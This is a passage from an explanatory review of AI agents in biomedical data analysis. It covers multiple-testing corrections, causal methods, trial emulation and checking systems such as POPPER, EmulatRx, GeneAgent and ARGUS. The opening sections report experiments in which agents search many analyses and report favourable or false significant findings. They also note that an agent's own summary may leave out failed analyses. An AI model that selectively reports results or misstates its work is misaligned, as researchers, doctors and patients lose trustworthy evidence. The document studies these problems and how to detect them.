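Several recent experiments, mostly with data from outside medicine, tested what an agent does when it is free to choose an analysis, which counts of papers cannot show. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), the simplest of these, gave a language model the same prompt and data repeatedly and found that the results differed between runs with identical settings. It recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. This is useful if researchers report every run, but reporting only the best one is another way to search for significance.

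*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Agents working on the same dataset received the same hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but their instructions differed in tone. Some were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were strongly encouraged to search for analyses that supported it. With that encouragement, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

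In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a clearer effect of a stated belief. They asked agents four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health (using NHANES data) and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer, with instructions to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. The gap widened again when they chose which model to report.

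One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and support, agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between their estimates was 40% as large as with the real data. Analytical choices alone can therefore produce much of the disagreement. Stated beliefs may have had a stronger effect here than in Bertran's experiment because each agent had 100 recorded results to choose from, but the two studies also used different models and measured different things.

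Reviewers often missed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40 reports, a majority of the human expert panel passed 31. The reviewers saw a description of the chosen analysis, as readers of a published paper would, but not the other 99 analyses.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave current agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Picking the best of about 15 independent tests would raise that rate to 54%, and picking the best of about 76 would raise it to 98%. The request invited a search, so these rates do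 not apply to an agent given a fixed analysis, but researchers looking for drug targets often make similarly open requests.

### Correcting for every test

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the twelve to 5% or less, even if the tests overlap. But it also lowers power, so a test with 80% power at the usual threshold has only about 47% at the corrected one. Restoring it to 80% would take about 75% more participants.

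In the example of 1,000 genes with twelve independent versions each, correcting for the twelve versions raises the probability that a reported link is true from 2% to about 17%. This is only slightly better than a single uncorrected test, because the prior is still 1%. The agent also needs to correct for the 1,000 genes. GWAS researchers correct for the number of variants by using a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. With 80% power, a result that passes this threshold has a more than 99.9% chance of reflecting a real association, even if only one variant in 10,000 has one. According to Spick and colleagues, stricter thresholds were among the measures that helped genomics deal with an earlier flood of findings that nobody could reproduce.

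The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which:

$p_{(k)} \leq \dfrac{k}{m} \times q$

Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate, and the researcher reports the k results with the smallest p-values. Suppose twelve tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other eight above 0.05. If q is 5%, the limits for the first four are about 0.004, 0.008, 0.0125 and 0.017. The procedure keeps three results, whereas Bonferroni keeps one. The guarantee covers the whole list, so it no longer holds if an agent picks only the most exciting of the three.

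Both methods need the total number of tests run, including those that found nothing. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each reported a link between depression and something NHANES measures, such as vitamin D or physical activity. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues treated them as 28 tests of one dataset, only 13 stayed significant. They used Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter variant that is valid however the tests are related. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept all 28, because every p-value in the list was below 0.05. The list did not include the tests that found nothing, so the correction could not account for them.

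Agents often correct their results for the number of tests they run, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not solve the problem of false patterns. An agent might plot 40 genes, test the five that look promising and correct for five tests. That correction is too weak because the agent chose the five after looking at the data for all 40.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring this selection by running the agent again. After the agent reports an analysis, they reset it and give it many random subsamples of the data. On each one, they record whether the agent chooses the same analysis and whether that analysis would have looked at least as significant as the original. The selection multiplier λ compares the two:

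$\lambda = \dfrac{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis} \mid \text{it looks favourable})}{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis})}$

The multiplier λ is how many times as often an agent chooses an analysis when its result is significant. If the results don't influence the choice, λ is 1. Otherwise, multiplying the p-value by λ corrects it. In one test with published data, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, despite explicit attempts to restrain its own search. With that multiplier, a p-value of 0.03 would become 0.073.

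In simulations, the method reduced false positives to about 5%. It requires the agent to behave consistently and describe its analysis accurately, and the repeated runs cost money. It also requires the user to finalize the instructions before seeing any results, because a decision made after reading the first report, such as asking for "the same thing, but in women", can't be replayed.

### Logs and preregistered plans

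Reviewers can count the tests only if they have a complete log of what the agent tried. The software that runs the agent should write this log, because the agent's own summary may leave out failed or abandoned analyses. The log should record each query and model with the data version, settings and result. It should continue across sessions so that a user cannot start again with a clean record. It should also include charts and summary tables, because an agent can use them to choose a test without calculating a p-value.

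Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having many agents run and record different analyses, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. When they applied it to human teams' analyses from an earlier study of immigration, 13.5% of the results were in the most extreme 5% of the range. A low m-value suggests selective reporting. A finding with a high m-value may still be false, because all the reasonable analyses may share the same confounding.

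A log in a fixed format can miss important choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the study's list of categories. One of these unlisted choices changed an analysis's conclusion. Logs should therefore keep the code as well as a structured summary. Even a complete log covers only one system, so it won't show whether a user ran the same data through another agent without reporting it.

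Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis and analysis plan before the results are known, which limits the search for patterns. For an agent, the plan could be a file that specifies the data version, who is included, the outcome, the adjustments, the test and the threshold. A program can then compare the file with the code and log, and list every difference. Some changes will have good reasons, such as a measurement fault discovered later, so a person should decide whether each one was justified. The report can still include analyses outside the plan, labelled as exploratory.

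Bertran and colleagues tested something close to this comparison. A separate language model read the full record of each run and checked the analysis against the quantity the researchers had specified. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions strongly encouraged finding support, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the difference in conclusions but did not remove it, because fixing only the quantity to estimate left too many other choices open, and many of the remaining analyses were individually defensible.

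Preregistration is also weaker when the data are already public, because a user could run an agent on NHANES, find a link, and only then register a plan to look for it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty in studies that use a language model to make measurements, such as judging from food diaries whether people ate less. Researchers can rerun the model immediately and as often as they like, so the paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. The equivalent for an agent studying drug targets would be to register the plan before a biobank's next data release.

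Corpas and colleagues expect easy testing to make the early stages of research more important, including how researchers generate and frame hypotheses and whether they preregister them. The formula supports this because a well-chosen hypothesis has a higher prior probability of being true, and no later correction can raise that prior.

### POPPER

Bonferroni and preregistration are awkward for an agent that decides on its next test after seeing the last one. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed a system called POPPER for this situation. It takes a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signal, and tests its consequences one at a time:

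1. A design agent proposes a consequence to test. It sees the earlier results and the names of the available tables and columns, but none of the data it has yet to use.
2. A language model scores how well the test bears on the main hypothesis, and the system discards irrelevant tests.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
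5. If the product reaches 1/α, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it returns to the first step, up to a maximum number of tests.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect. It works like the winnings from a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10, however cleverly they choose the bets or decide when to stop. In the same way, if α is 0.1, a false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of reaching a product of 10. The conversion is:

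$e = \kappa \times p^{\kappa - 1}, \quad 0 < \kappa < 1$

The published ZAP70 example matches a κ of 0.5. A test of whether the proteins bind each other gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. A test of whether the genes are active in the same tissues gave 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth, on rare variants, gave 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.78, well above 10. This is half of what the three completed tests would give on their own, perhaps because the failed test was counted as a p-value of 1, which halves the total.

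The 10% guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the tests. Second, each p-value must be valid given the data already used, and the agents' training must be independent of the data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on results so far. Software can easily enforce the stopping rule, but the other two assumptions are harder to meet. ZAP70 and interleukin-2, for instance, are both active mainly in T cells, so their activity would rise and fall together across tissues even if neither affected the other. The language models have also probably read papers based on the same public databases.

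Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns in the data so that no real relationships remained. They used a general set of research hypotheses, DiscoveryBench, and two sets on genes that might regulate immune signals. The target was 10%:

| False positive rate | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
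| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point. POPPER's power was 58% to 64%. Nine human experts who worked on the interleukin-2 hypotheses had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

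The result depended heavily on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, even though the mathematics was the same. Newer models would probably do better. Shuffled data are an easier test than real data, because shuffling removes both real relationships and misleading ones, such as the one between genes active in T cells.

POPPER's guarantee applies to one hypothesis at a time. If an agent submits 1,000 gene hypotheses of which 10 are true, a system with a 10% error rate and 60% power will accept about 6 true and 99 false hypotheses, so about 6% of those it accepts will be true. Huang and colleagues suggest extending POPPER to control the false discovery rate. Without that extension, a user with many hypotheses needs a much higher threshold than 10.

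## Telling causes from associations

An association can pass every correction for multiple testing and still mislead doctors, because those corrections deal only with chance. For example, an agent might find that patients on a drug die more often than other patients, with a p-value of one in a billion. The drug may be causing the deaths, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients.

Agents have two main ways to investigate causes without a new trial. Mendelian randomization uses inherited variants as natural experiments, and target trial emulation analyses patient records as if they came from a trial. Each method addresses only some of the biases below.

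### How a real pattern can mislead

In patient records, the usual problem is confounding by indication, where the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and 1,000 have a mild form, and 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones die, with or without treatment. Doctors give a useless drug to 800 of the severe cases and 200 of the mild ones. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 340 die, compared with 160 of the 1,000 untreated, so the drug appears to more than double the death rate.

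The way people enter a dataset can also create an association. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of a town of 10,000 people, and the hospital admits all the people who have at least one of them, and only those people. Among the 1,900 people admitted, 10% of those with the first disease have the second, compared with 100% of those without the first. In the hospital's records, the first disease therefore seems to protect against the second. Real hospitals admit people for many reasons, so the effect is usually weaker. Selection may also affect the Virtual Biotech's associations between target genes and trial success, because companies chose which targets to test.

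In reverse causation, the supposed effect is the cause. A gene may be unusually active in an inflamed bowel because inflammation switched it on. In that case, a drug against its protein might do nothing for the disease.

A program can easily make errors about time. Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care and 100 die in the first week. On day 7, doctors give half of the 900 survivors a drug that has no effect. By day 28, another 45 patients have died in each half. An agent that labels everyone as "treated" or "untreated" and counts deaths from admission finds that 10% of the treated patients died (45 of 450), compared with 26% of the untreated (145 of 550). This error, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias, occurs because patients had to survive the first week to get the drug, so all 100 early deaths were counted in the untreated group.

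### Mendelian randomization

Each parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene, more or less at random. If one version of a gene raises the level of a protein, people who inherit that version resemble the treated group in a trial of a therapy that raises the same protein. The disease cannot have changed the version they inherited, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation.

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, but a genetic variant that raises HDL with little effect on other blood fats did not lower the risk. Several drugs that raised HDL also failed in large trials.

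The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The variant affects the exposure, such as the level of the protein.
2. The variant and the disease have no common cause. Ancestry can break this assumption if an allele is more common in a population that also has a different diet.
3. The variant affects the disease only through the exposure.

An agent can easily test the first assumption in GWAS data. It can look for evidence against the other two but cannot prove them.

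With one variant, the estimated effect of the exposure on the disease is a ratio:

$\hat{\theta} = \dfrac{\hat{\beta}_{Y}}{\hat{\beta}_{X}}$

Here $\hat{\beta}_{Y}$ is the variant's effect on the outcome and $\hat{\beta}_{X}$ is its effect on the exposure. Suppose each copy of an allele raises a protein by 0.5 units and the log odds of a disease by 0.10. The ratio is 0.20, so each extra unit of the protein multiplies the odds of disease by $e^{0.20}$, or 1.22. Lowering the protein by one unit should reduce the odds by about 18%, although a year of treatment may have a smaller effect than a lifelong difference.

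If the standard error of the outcome effect is 0.02, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.04, because the calculation divides both the outcome effect and its standard error by 0.5, the variant's effect on the exposure. The p-value therefore hardly changes. With a single variant, Mendelian randomization mostly rescales a GWAS result, and the causal claim depends on the method's assumptions.

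The third assumption fails when a variant affects the disease by another route, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. If $\alpha$ is the effect by that other route, the ratio becomes:

$\dfrac{\beta_Y}{\beta_X} = \theta + \dfrac{\alpha}{\beta_X}$

Suppose the protein in the example has no effect on the disease, but the variant also changes a second protein, and that change raises the log odds by 0.10. The ratio is still 0.20, and a company that developed a drug against the first protein would waste its money. If the first protein does have an effect of 0.20 but the change in the second protein lowers the log odds by 0.10, the ratio is zero and the agent misses a real target. The error is larger when the variant has a weak effect on the first protein. If the variant raised that protein by only 0.1 units, the change in the second protein would add 1.0 to the ratio instead of 0.20.

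A variant's second effect is harmless if it lies on the path from the protein to the disease. For example, if a variant raises the level of a protein, which raises blood pressure, which causes strokes, the variant is still a valid test of whether the protein causes strokes. The GWAS tables may look the same when the second effect lies outside that path, so someone has to know the biology to tell the two cases apart.

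Agents can also compare several variants. If ten variants affect a protein through different mechanisms and all give a ratio near 0.20, they are unlikely to share the same second route. The MR-Egger method estimates the average effect of the other routes, but assumes that the size of those effects is unrelated to how strongly each variant affects the exposure. These comparisons work best for exposures such as cholesterol, which many genes influence. For a single drug target, an agent may have only one or two usable variants close to the gene.

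### Colocalization

Another problem is that a variant close to the gene may raise the protein's level while a neighbouring variant that people inherit with it causes the disease through a different gene. A GWAS would link both variants to the disease, and the ratio would wrongly indicate that the protein contributes to it.

Colocalization tests whether the same genetic variant affects both a protein and a disease by comparing their patterns of association across the whole stretch of DNA. The standard method gives a probability to each of five explanations: no signal for either trait, a signal for the protein alone, a signal for the disease alone, two signals from different variants, or two signals from one shared variant. Researchers often require a probability of at least 80% for the shared variant. If most of the probability goes to different variants, the agent should drop the Mendelian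 randomization result. If most of it goes to a signal for the protein alone, the disease data may be too weak to show whether the two traits share a variant.

The standard method assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region, so two nearby causal variants can make its result wrong. Passing the check also does not rule out pleiotropy. A variant in a stretch of DNA that controls two genes would produce a shared signal for both proteins and the disease, even if only one of the proteins affected the disease.

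An agent that runs colocalization as well as Mendelian randomization does better than many of the formulaic papers based on public GWAS tables, but it still needs a reason to think that the variant acts through the protein under study.

### Target trial emulation

Many questions have no suitable variant, such as whether to start a drug on the first or the third day of an illness. Hospital and insurance records may contain thousands of patients who had each treatment. In target trial emulation, researchers first write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* lists the elements to specify, shown here for the useless drug from the intensive care example:

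| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults alive on day 7 of intensive care who have not had the drug |
| Treatment strategies | Start the drug on day 7, or do not start it |
| Assignment | Chance in the trial, matching on recorded characteristics in the emulation |
| Follow-up | From day 7 to day 28 |
| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| Causal contrast | The effect of starting the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it |
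| Analysis plan | Compare death rates in matched patients |

This protocol removes the immortal time bias by starting follow-up on day 7 for both groups. In each group, 45 of 450 patients die. The untreated group no longer includes the 100 patients who died before day 7, because they never became eligible.

Aligning the start is harder when doctors can give a treatment at any time within a window. *Early versus deferred intravenous calcium in patients with sepsis and ionized hypocalcemia* compared giving calcium within two hours of a low blood test with giving none for at least six hours. The researchers put a copy of each patient in both groups and stopped following a copy when the patient's treatment departed from that group's strategy. A patient who died after one hour without calcium had followed both strategies, so the death counts in both groups. Because copies drop out for reasons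 related to health, such analyses normally have to give more weight to similar patients who remain.

Turning a protocol into a database query changes its meaning slightly. *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer’s disease drug repurposing with real-world data* looked for existing drugs that might prevent Alzheimer's in people with mild cognitive impairment. Its hypothetical trial excluded anyone with a history of dementia, but the emulation excluded only people with a dementia record in the previous five years, so someone with undiagnosed dementia could still enter.

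Researchers usually adjust for confounding with a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient gets the treatment given the recorded characteristics. They match treated and untreated patients with similar scores. This method cannot remove confounding by something missing from the records. In the earlier example, matching correctly shows that the drug does nothing if the records include severity. If they don't, the treated patients still die twice as often, even though the groups can look balanced on every recorded characteristic.

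*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) states that trial emulation "approximates but does not replicate randomization" and calls this limitation irreducible. It also warns that doctors test sick patients more often. A missing blood test may therefore mean the patient looked well, and an agent that fills the gap with an average value loses that information.

### EmulatRx

EmulatRx, described in a July 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, uses agents to carry out emulations and improve the design of future trials. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes the system's five agents. The Supervisor manages the work and combines the results. The Trialist extracts eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes from past studies. The Informatician turns these into queries of patient records, the Clinician checks that the design makes medical sense,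 and the Statistician estimates the treatment's effect.

The developers of EmulatRx tested it on heart failure, septic shock, kidney injury, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. According to Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026), the records for the first three came from MIMIC-IV, a public intensive care database, and those for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's came from five New York City health systems. The consultancy also notes that nobody has run a trial using a protocol that EmulatRx produced.

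Weill Cornell reports that the system reproduced "many" known treatment effects but gives no number. More detail is available for what appears to be an earlier version, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TrialGenie*, tested on MIMIC-IV with the same five agents. They reported three emulations, all run on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. A hazard ratio below 1 means that treated patients had the outcome at a lower rate:

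| Question | Rows of data | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nesiritide for acute heart failure | 6,971 | 0.73 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.84) |
| Dialysis or similar treatment for severe kidney injury | 5,562 | 0.875 (p = 0.13) |
| Hydrocortisone for septic shock | 1,153 | 1.20 (p = 0.058) |

ASCEND-HF, the trial that Li and colleagues emulated, enrolled about 7,000 patients and found that nesiritide had no significant effect on death or on readmission for heart failure within 30 days. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the apparent benefit in their emulation as consistent with existing evidence. The agents' second method gave a 30-day hazard ratio of 0.98, which is practically no effect. A doctor who relied on the 0.73 estimate would be prescribing a drug that the trial did not support.

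The hydrocortisone result leaned towards harm, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not match the original trial. They suggest that the drug's effect may differ between groups of patients. Confounding by indication is at least as plausible, because doctors often add hydrocortisone when a patient's blood pressure does not respond to other drugs.

Li and colleagues also tested the Statistician on simulated data, where the right answer was known. For true hazard ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, it estimated 0.63, 1.04, 1.75 and 2.81. They conclude that it reliably recovers the truth, but the 95% interval for the first estimate was 0.54 to 0.74, which excludes 0.5. In terms of risk, the agent estimated a reduction of 10 percentage points when the true reduction was about 18. The four language models all produced identical estimates because they chose the same matching method, so their agreement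 does not independently confirm the results.

The Informatician also made errors when writing the queries. Across five trials, GPT-4o made 12 errors and Phi-4 made 47. About half of Phi-4's were syntax errors, which usually stop a program. Another 19 linked a medical term to the wrong database code, and a query with that mistake can run normally but return the wrong patients. Both models are old, and current ones would probably write better queries.

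Two features of the design are more worrying than the coding errors. When the overall effect is not significant, the Statistician can split the patients into subgroups and test each one. It can also measure how each eligibility rule changes the hazard ratio, so that the other agents can consider dropping rules. Both are reasonable ways to look for ideas for a new trial, but an emulation is supposed to fix its protocol before anyone sees the outcomes, so an estimate from a protocol that the agents have revised this way is exploratory.

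The Clinician may propose further adjustments when a result conflicts with the medical literature. This can catch mistakes, but it also biases results towards published answers. Agreement with a famous trial is therefore weaker evidence that the system would be right about a question no trial has answered.

Researchers using EmulatRx can follow the agents' exchanges, pause the process, correct a decision or ask an agent to reconsider. The system learns from their corrections. The best time to intervene is before the Statistician agent runs, because seeing the hazard ratio may influence an expert's judgment.

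### RCT-DUPLICATE and the record of human emulations

Careful human researchers do not always get the same results as trials either. In the RCT-DUPLICATE programme, they emulated 32 trials using three US insurance claims databases. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* reports that they chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria they could measure in claims. This selection made the conditions favourable for emulation.

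The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A later analysis of 29 pairs traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some began treatment in hospital, which claims data do not show. Some made patients stop their existing drugs when they joined, which is unusual in ordinary care. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and patients in everyday practice may stop taking it before then.

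A correlation shows only whether larger effects in trials go with larger effects in emulations. To judge single pairs, the programme also used a standardised difference, which *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* gives as:

$Z = \dfrac{\hat{\theta}_{RCT} - \hat{\theta}_{RWE}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2_{RCT} + \hat{\sigma}^2_{RWE}}}$

Z is the trial's estimate minus the emulation's, divided by their combined standard error. A pair agrees if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. This test is lenient when the studies are imprecise. For example, if a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.80, an emulation finds 1.00 and both have a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale, Z is about −1.6. The pair counts as agreeing, even though the trial suggests that the drug helps and the emulation suggests that it has no effect.

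The broadest comparison so far is by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. They collected 106 pairs, each matching an emulation with a trial, from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the paired results was only 0.58. By the standardised difference, 84 pairs (79%) agreed, whereas about 95% should have agreed if chance were the only source of disagreement. For the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial's design more closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% agreed.

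Even these figures may make the method look better than it is, because researchers who emulate a published trial know what answer to expect, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol. The study of semaglutide and tirzepatide included a harder test, a comparison with the SURPASS-CVOT trial, whose results came out later.

EmulatRx and RCT-DUPLICATE cannot yet be compared fairly. A fair comparison would require the agents to emulate the same trials with the same data, following protocols fixed in advance. The three TrialGenie cases are far too few to estimate a rate of agreement, and one of them had no named trial to match. For now, the results of human researchers are a reasonable guide to the most trust an agent's emulation deserves. Roughly one in five emulations in the review differed from its trial by more than the test allowed, even though the researchers had chosen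 questions they thought the data could answer.

### Choices that need medical knowledge

Patient records show what doctors did but seldom why. Whoever chooses what to adjust for has to know why a doctor might prefer one treatment over another, including reasons that are rarely recorded, such as how frail a patient looks. An analysis can also adjust for too much. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment hides the benefit.

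Choosing which treatment strategies to compare requires similar knowledge. TrialGenie compared patients with severe kidney injury who received dialysis with those who did not. Kidney specialists usually run trials of early against delayed dialysis, because they cannot ethically withhold it from someone who will die without it. The agents' comparison therefore does not match a choice that a doctor would face with such a patient. If follow-up began before dialysis did, the comparison would also include immortal time.

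When many patients had no lactate result, TrialGenie's agents could discuss using base excess, another blood measurement, instead. The two often change together in septic shock, but kidney failure also changes base excess, so the substitution could include patients who have kidney failure rather than septic shock.

There is little evidence on how well agents make these choices. Experts rated the Clinician's answers for factual correctness at 4.85 out of 5 with GPT-4o and 4.57 with Phi-4, but a factually correct answer can still omit an important confounder. In a simulation where a drug's effect depended on how ill patients were, two models split the patients at a severity score of 8 and two at 7. The drug significantly helped the sicker group when the cut-off was 8 (hazard ratio 0.73), but the benefit was smaller and just short of significance when it was 7 (hazard ratio 0.83).

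The main simulations did not test whether an agent would notice a missing confounder, because illness severity and age determined who got the treatment and both were already in the table. With a real hospital database, the agent would have to recognise that a confounder was missing and either find a substitute or report that it could not answer the question from the records.

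## Automatic checks and tests of the agent

Many errors, though not a missing confounder, leave traces in a table, and software can look for them while the agent is working. Developers can also test an agent before anyone uses it, for instance on data from which they have removed any real effect. A check is useful only if it catches errors that the agent would miss, which depends on how different the check is from the agent.

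### Fixed code and source links

One of the simplest safeguards is to give some of the language model's work to tested software, which can do the calculations, apply the thresholds and label the results.

Labelling a result correctly matters as much as calculating it correctly. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that left the labelling to a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The prototype was examining whether a variant changes how a protein called SP1 binds to DNA. A prediction program put the probability of binding at 0.7% with the usual allele and 0.09% with the other. The odds differ about eightfold, and the language model reported "a gain in binding". But the program counts anything below 50% as no binding, so by that rule SP1 binds neither allele and there is no gain. A line of code comparing both probabilities with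 50% prevents this mistake every time.

Besides looking up cited papers, a program can use source links to confirm that each quoted passage appears word for word in its source and that every number in the report matches the output of the logged code. Neither check shows that a passage supports the claim, and some of EviSearch's cited values were wrong.

The final report also has to preserve the links. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that OpenScientist, their open-source agent, wrote its reports from summaries of its findings instead of going back to the data, and that its literature summaries did not track citations clearly. If an early summary contained an error, a reader of the report would have had trouble tracing it.

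### GeneAgent

When an experiment picks out a group of genes, such as those that are unusually active in a tumour, biologists want to know what the genes do together. A language model can suggest an answer but may invent functions for some of the genes. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, present an agent that checks GPT-4's answers against databases. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4 proposes a name for the biological process and writes several paragraphs about the genes' roles.
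2. A verification agent breaks the answer into separate claims, such as "these genes take part in RTK signalling". It uses the gene names to query 18 databases and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. GeneAgent corrects the process name and then checks the explanation in the same way, which gives the name a second check.
4. It combines the verification reports into a final answer.

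Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known functions, each containing between 3 and 456 genes. To stop the agent from looking up the answer, they did not let it verify a gene set against the database that the set came from. GeneAgent made 15,903 claims. The verification agent supported 84% of them, partially supported 1%, refuted 8% and gave no clear decision on the remaining 7%. The unsupported claims were spread over 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of these.

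The final names were only slightly better than GPT-4's unchecked ones. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average for the largest group of gene sets rose from 0.689 to 0.705. Perfect matches were rare but rose from 3 to 15.

The gain may be small partly because the databases can show whether a claim is true but not whether it answers the question. For a set of genes that regulate how proteins join into clusters, GeneAgent's final name was "protein sorting and lipid transport". Some of the genes may well have those functions, so a database could support the claim even though it misses what the genes have in common. Databases also contain only the functions that curators have recorded, so a correct claim about a newly discovered function would look unsupported. Such claims are often the ones researchers most want.

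To assess the checks, reviewers examined 132 claims from ten gene sets by hand. They agreed with each other on 124 claims (93.9%). This figure measures only how consistent the reviewers were, not how accurate GeneAgent was, since two reviewers who both thought a check was wrong would also count as agreeing.

### ARGUS

After the SP1 error, Dutta and colleagues built ARGUS so that the language model never interprets the evidence. ARGUS analyzes variants outside genes that may change the binding of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off.

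For each transcription factor, a prediction model estimates the probability that the factor binds each allele, and fixed code labels the result as a gain, a loss, a change in strength, no change or no binding. ARGUS then looks for evidence that could refute the label. It first searches ADASTRA, a database of experiments that measured whether a factor binds one allele more than the other. If that does not settle the question, it checks how well each allele matches the DNA sequence the factor typically binds, and then whether the variant lies in a known control region. Fixed code interprets every result, and only experimental data can confirm or overturn a prediction. If the evidence is mixed or missing, ARGUS abstains. A language model writes the report from facts that already have labels, including one that shows whether it may claim experimental support.

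Dutta and colleagues tested ARGUS on rs6983267, a variant associated with cancer risk, and four transcription factors. For FOXA1, the prediction model gave a 99.5% probability of binding with either allele, which suggests no difference. But in 15 experiments recorded in ADASTRA, FOXA1 bound one allele more strongly, so ARGUS overturned the prediction. The model's output was too close to its maximum to show a difference. The prediction for SP1 was almost the same, but there were no experiments on SP1 at this position, so ARGUS abstained.

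It also abstained on RAD21, for which five experiments had found no significant preference. This was right, because a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect. For KLF6, the prediction model and the DNA sequence pointed in opposite directions.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that hallucination is avoidable when language models interpret biology. Their evidence is weak. They tested five predictions at two variants, and ARGUS abstained on four of the five. They did not measure how often a language model hallucinates with and without ARGUS's design, and they say that their evaluation is not a controlled measurement. They also asked GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to interpret the same variant and found the answers overconfident, but they describe this as an informal observation. The SP1 error came from a much smaller model than any of these.

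In ARGUS, code applies a fixed threshold of 50% to decide whether binding has changed, so a language model cannot turn two probabilities below 50% into a verdict of change. The model could still describe the verdict wrongly in the report, and Dutta and colleagues have not yet evaluated the reports' accuracy. The fixed threshold can also mislead, because a change from 49% to 51% counts as a gain of binding even though the difference is tiny.

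In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose which database ARGUS should query next. The five verdicts stayed the same, and the system needed 9 queries instead of 13. This division of work is sensible because a poor choice of database would waste a query or lead ARGUS to abstain, but would not change the rules for judging evidence.

### When checkers share faults

Checking a database can't reveal some problems, such as an untested rival explanation. Developers therefore add critic agents, which read a plan or a finished analysis as a peer reviewer would. The Virtual Biotech has one. WashU's *Global consortium launches AI tools to accelerate Alzheimer’s research, treatments* (2026) describes another, Reviewer Three, which is an open-source critic for grant proposals, manuscripts and experimental designs.

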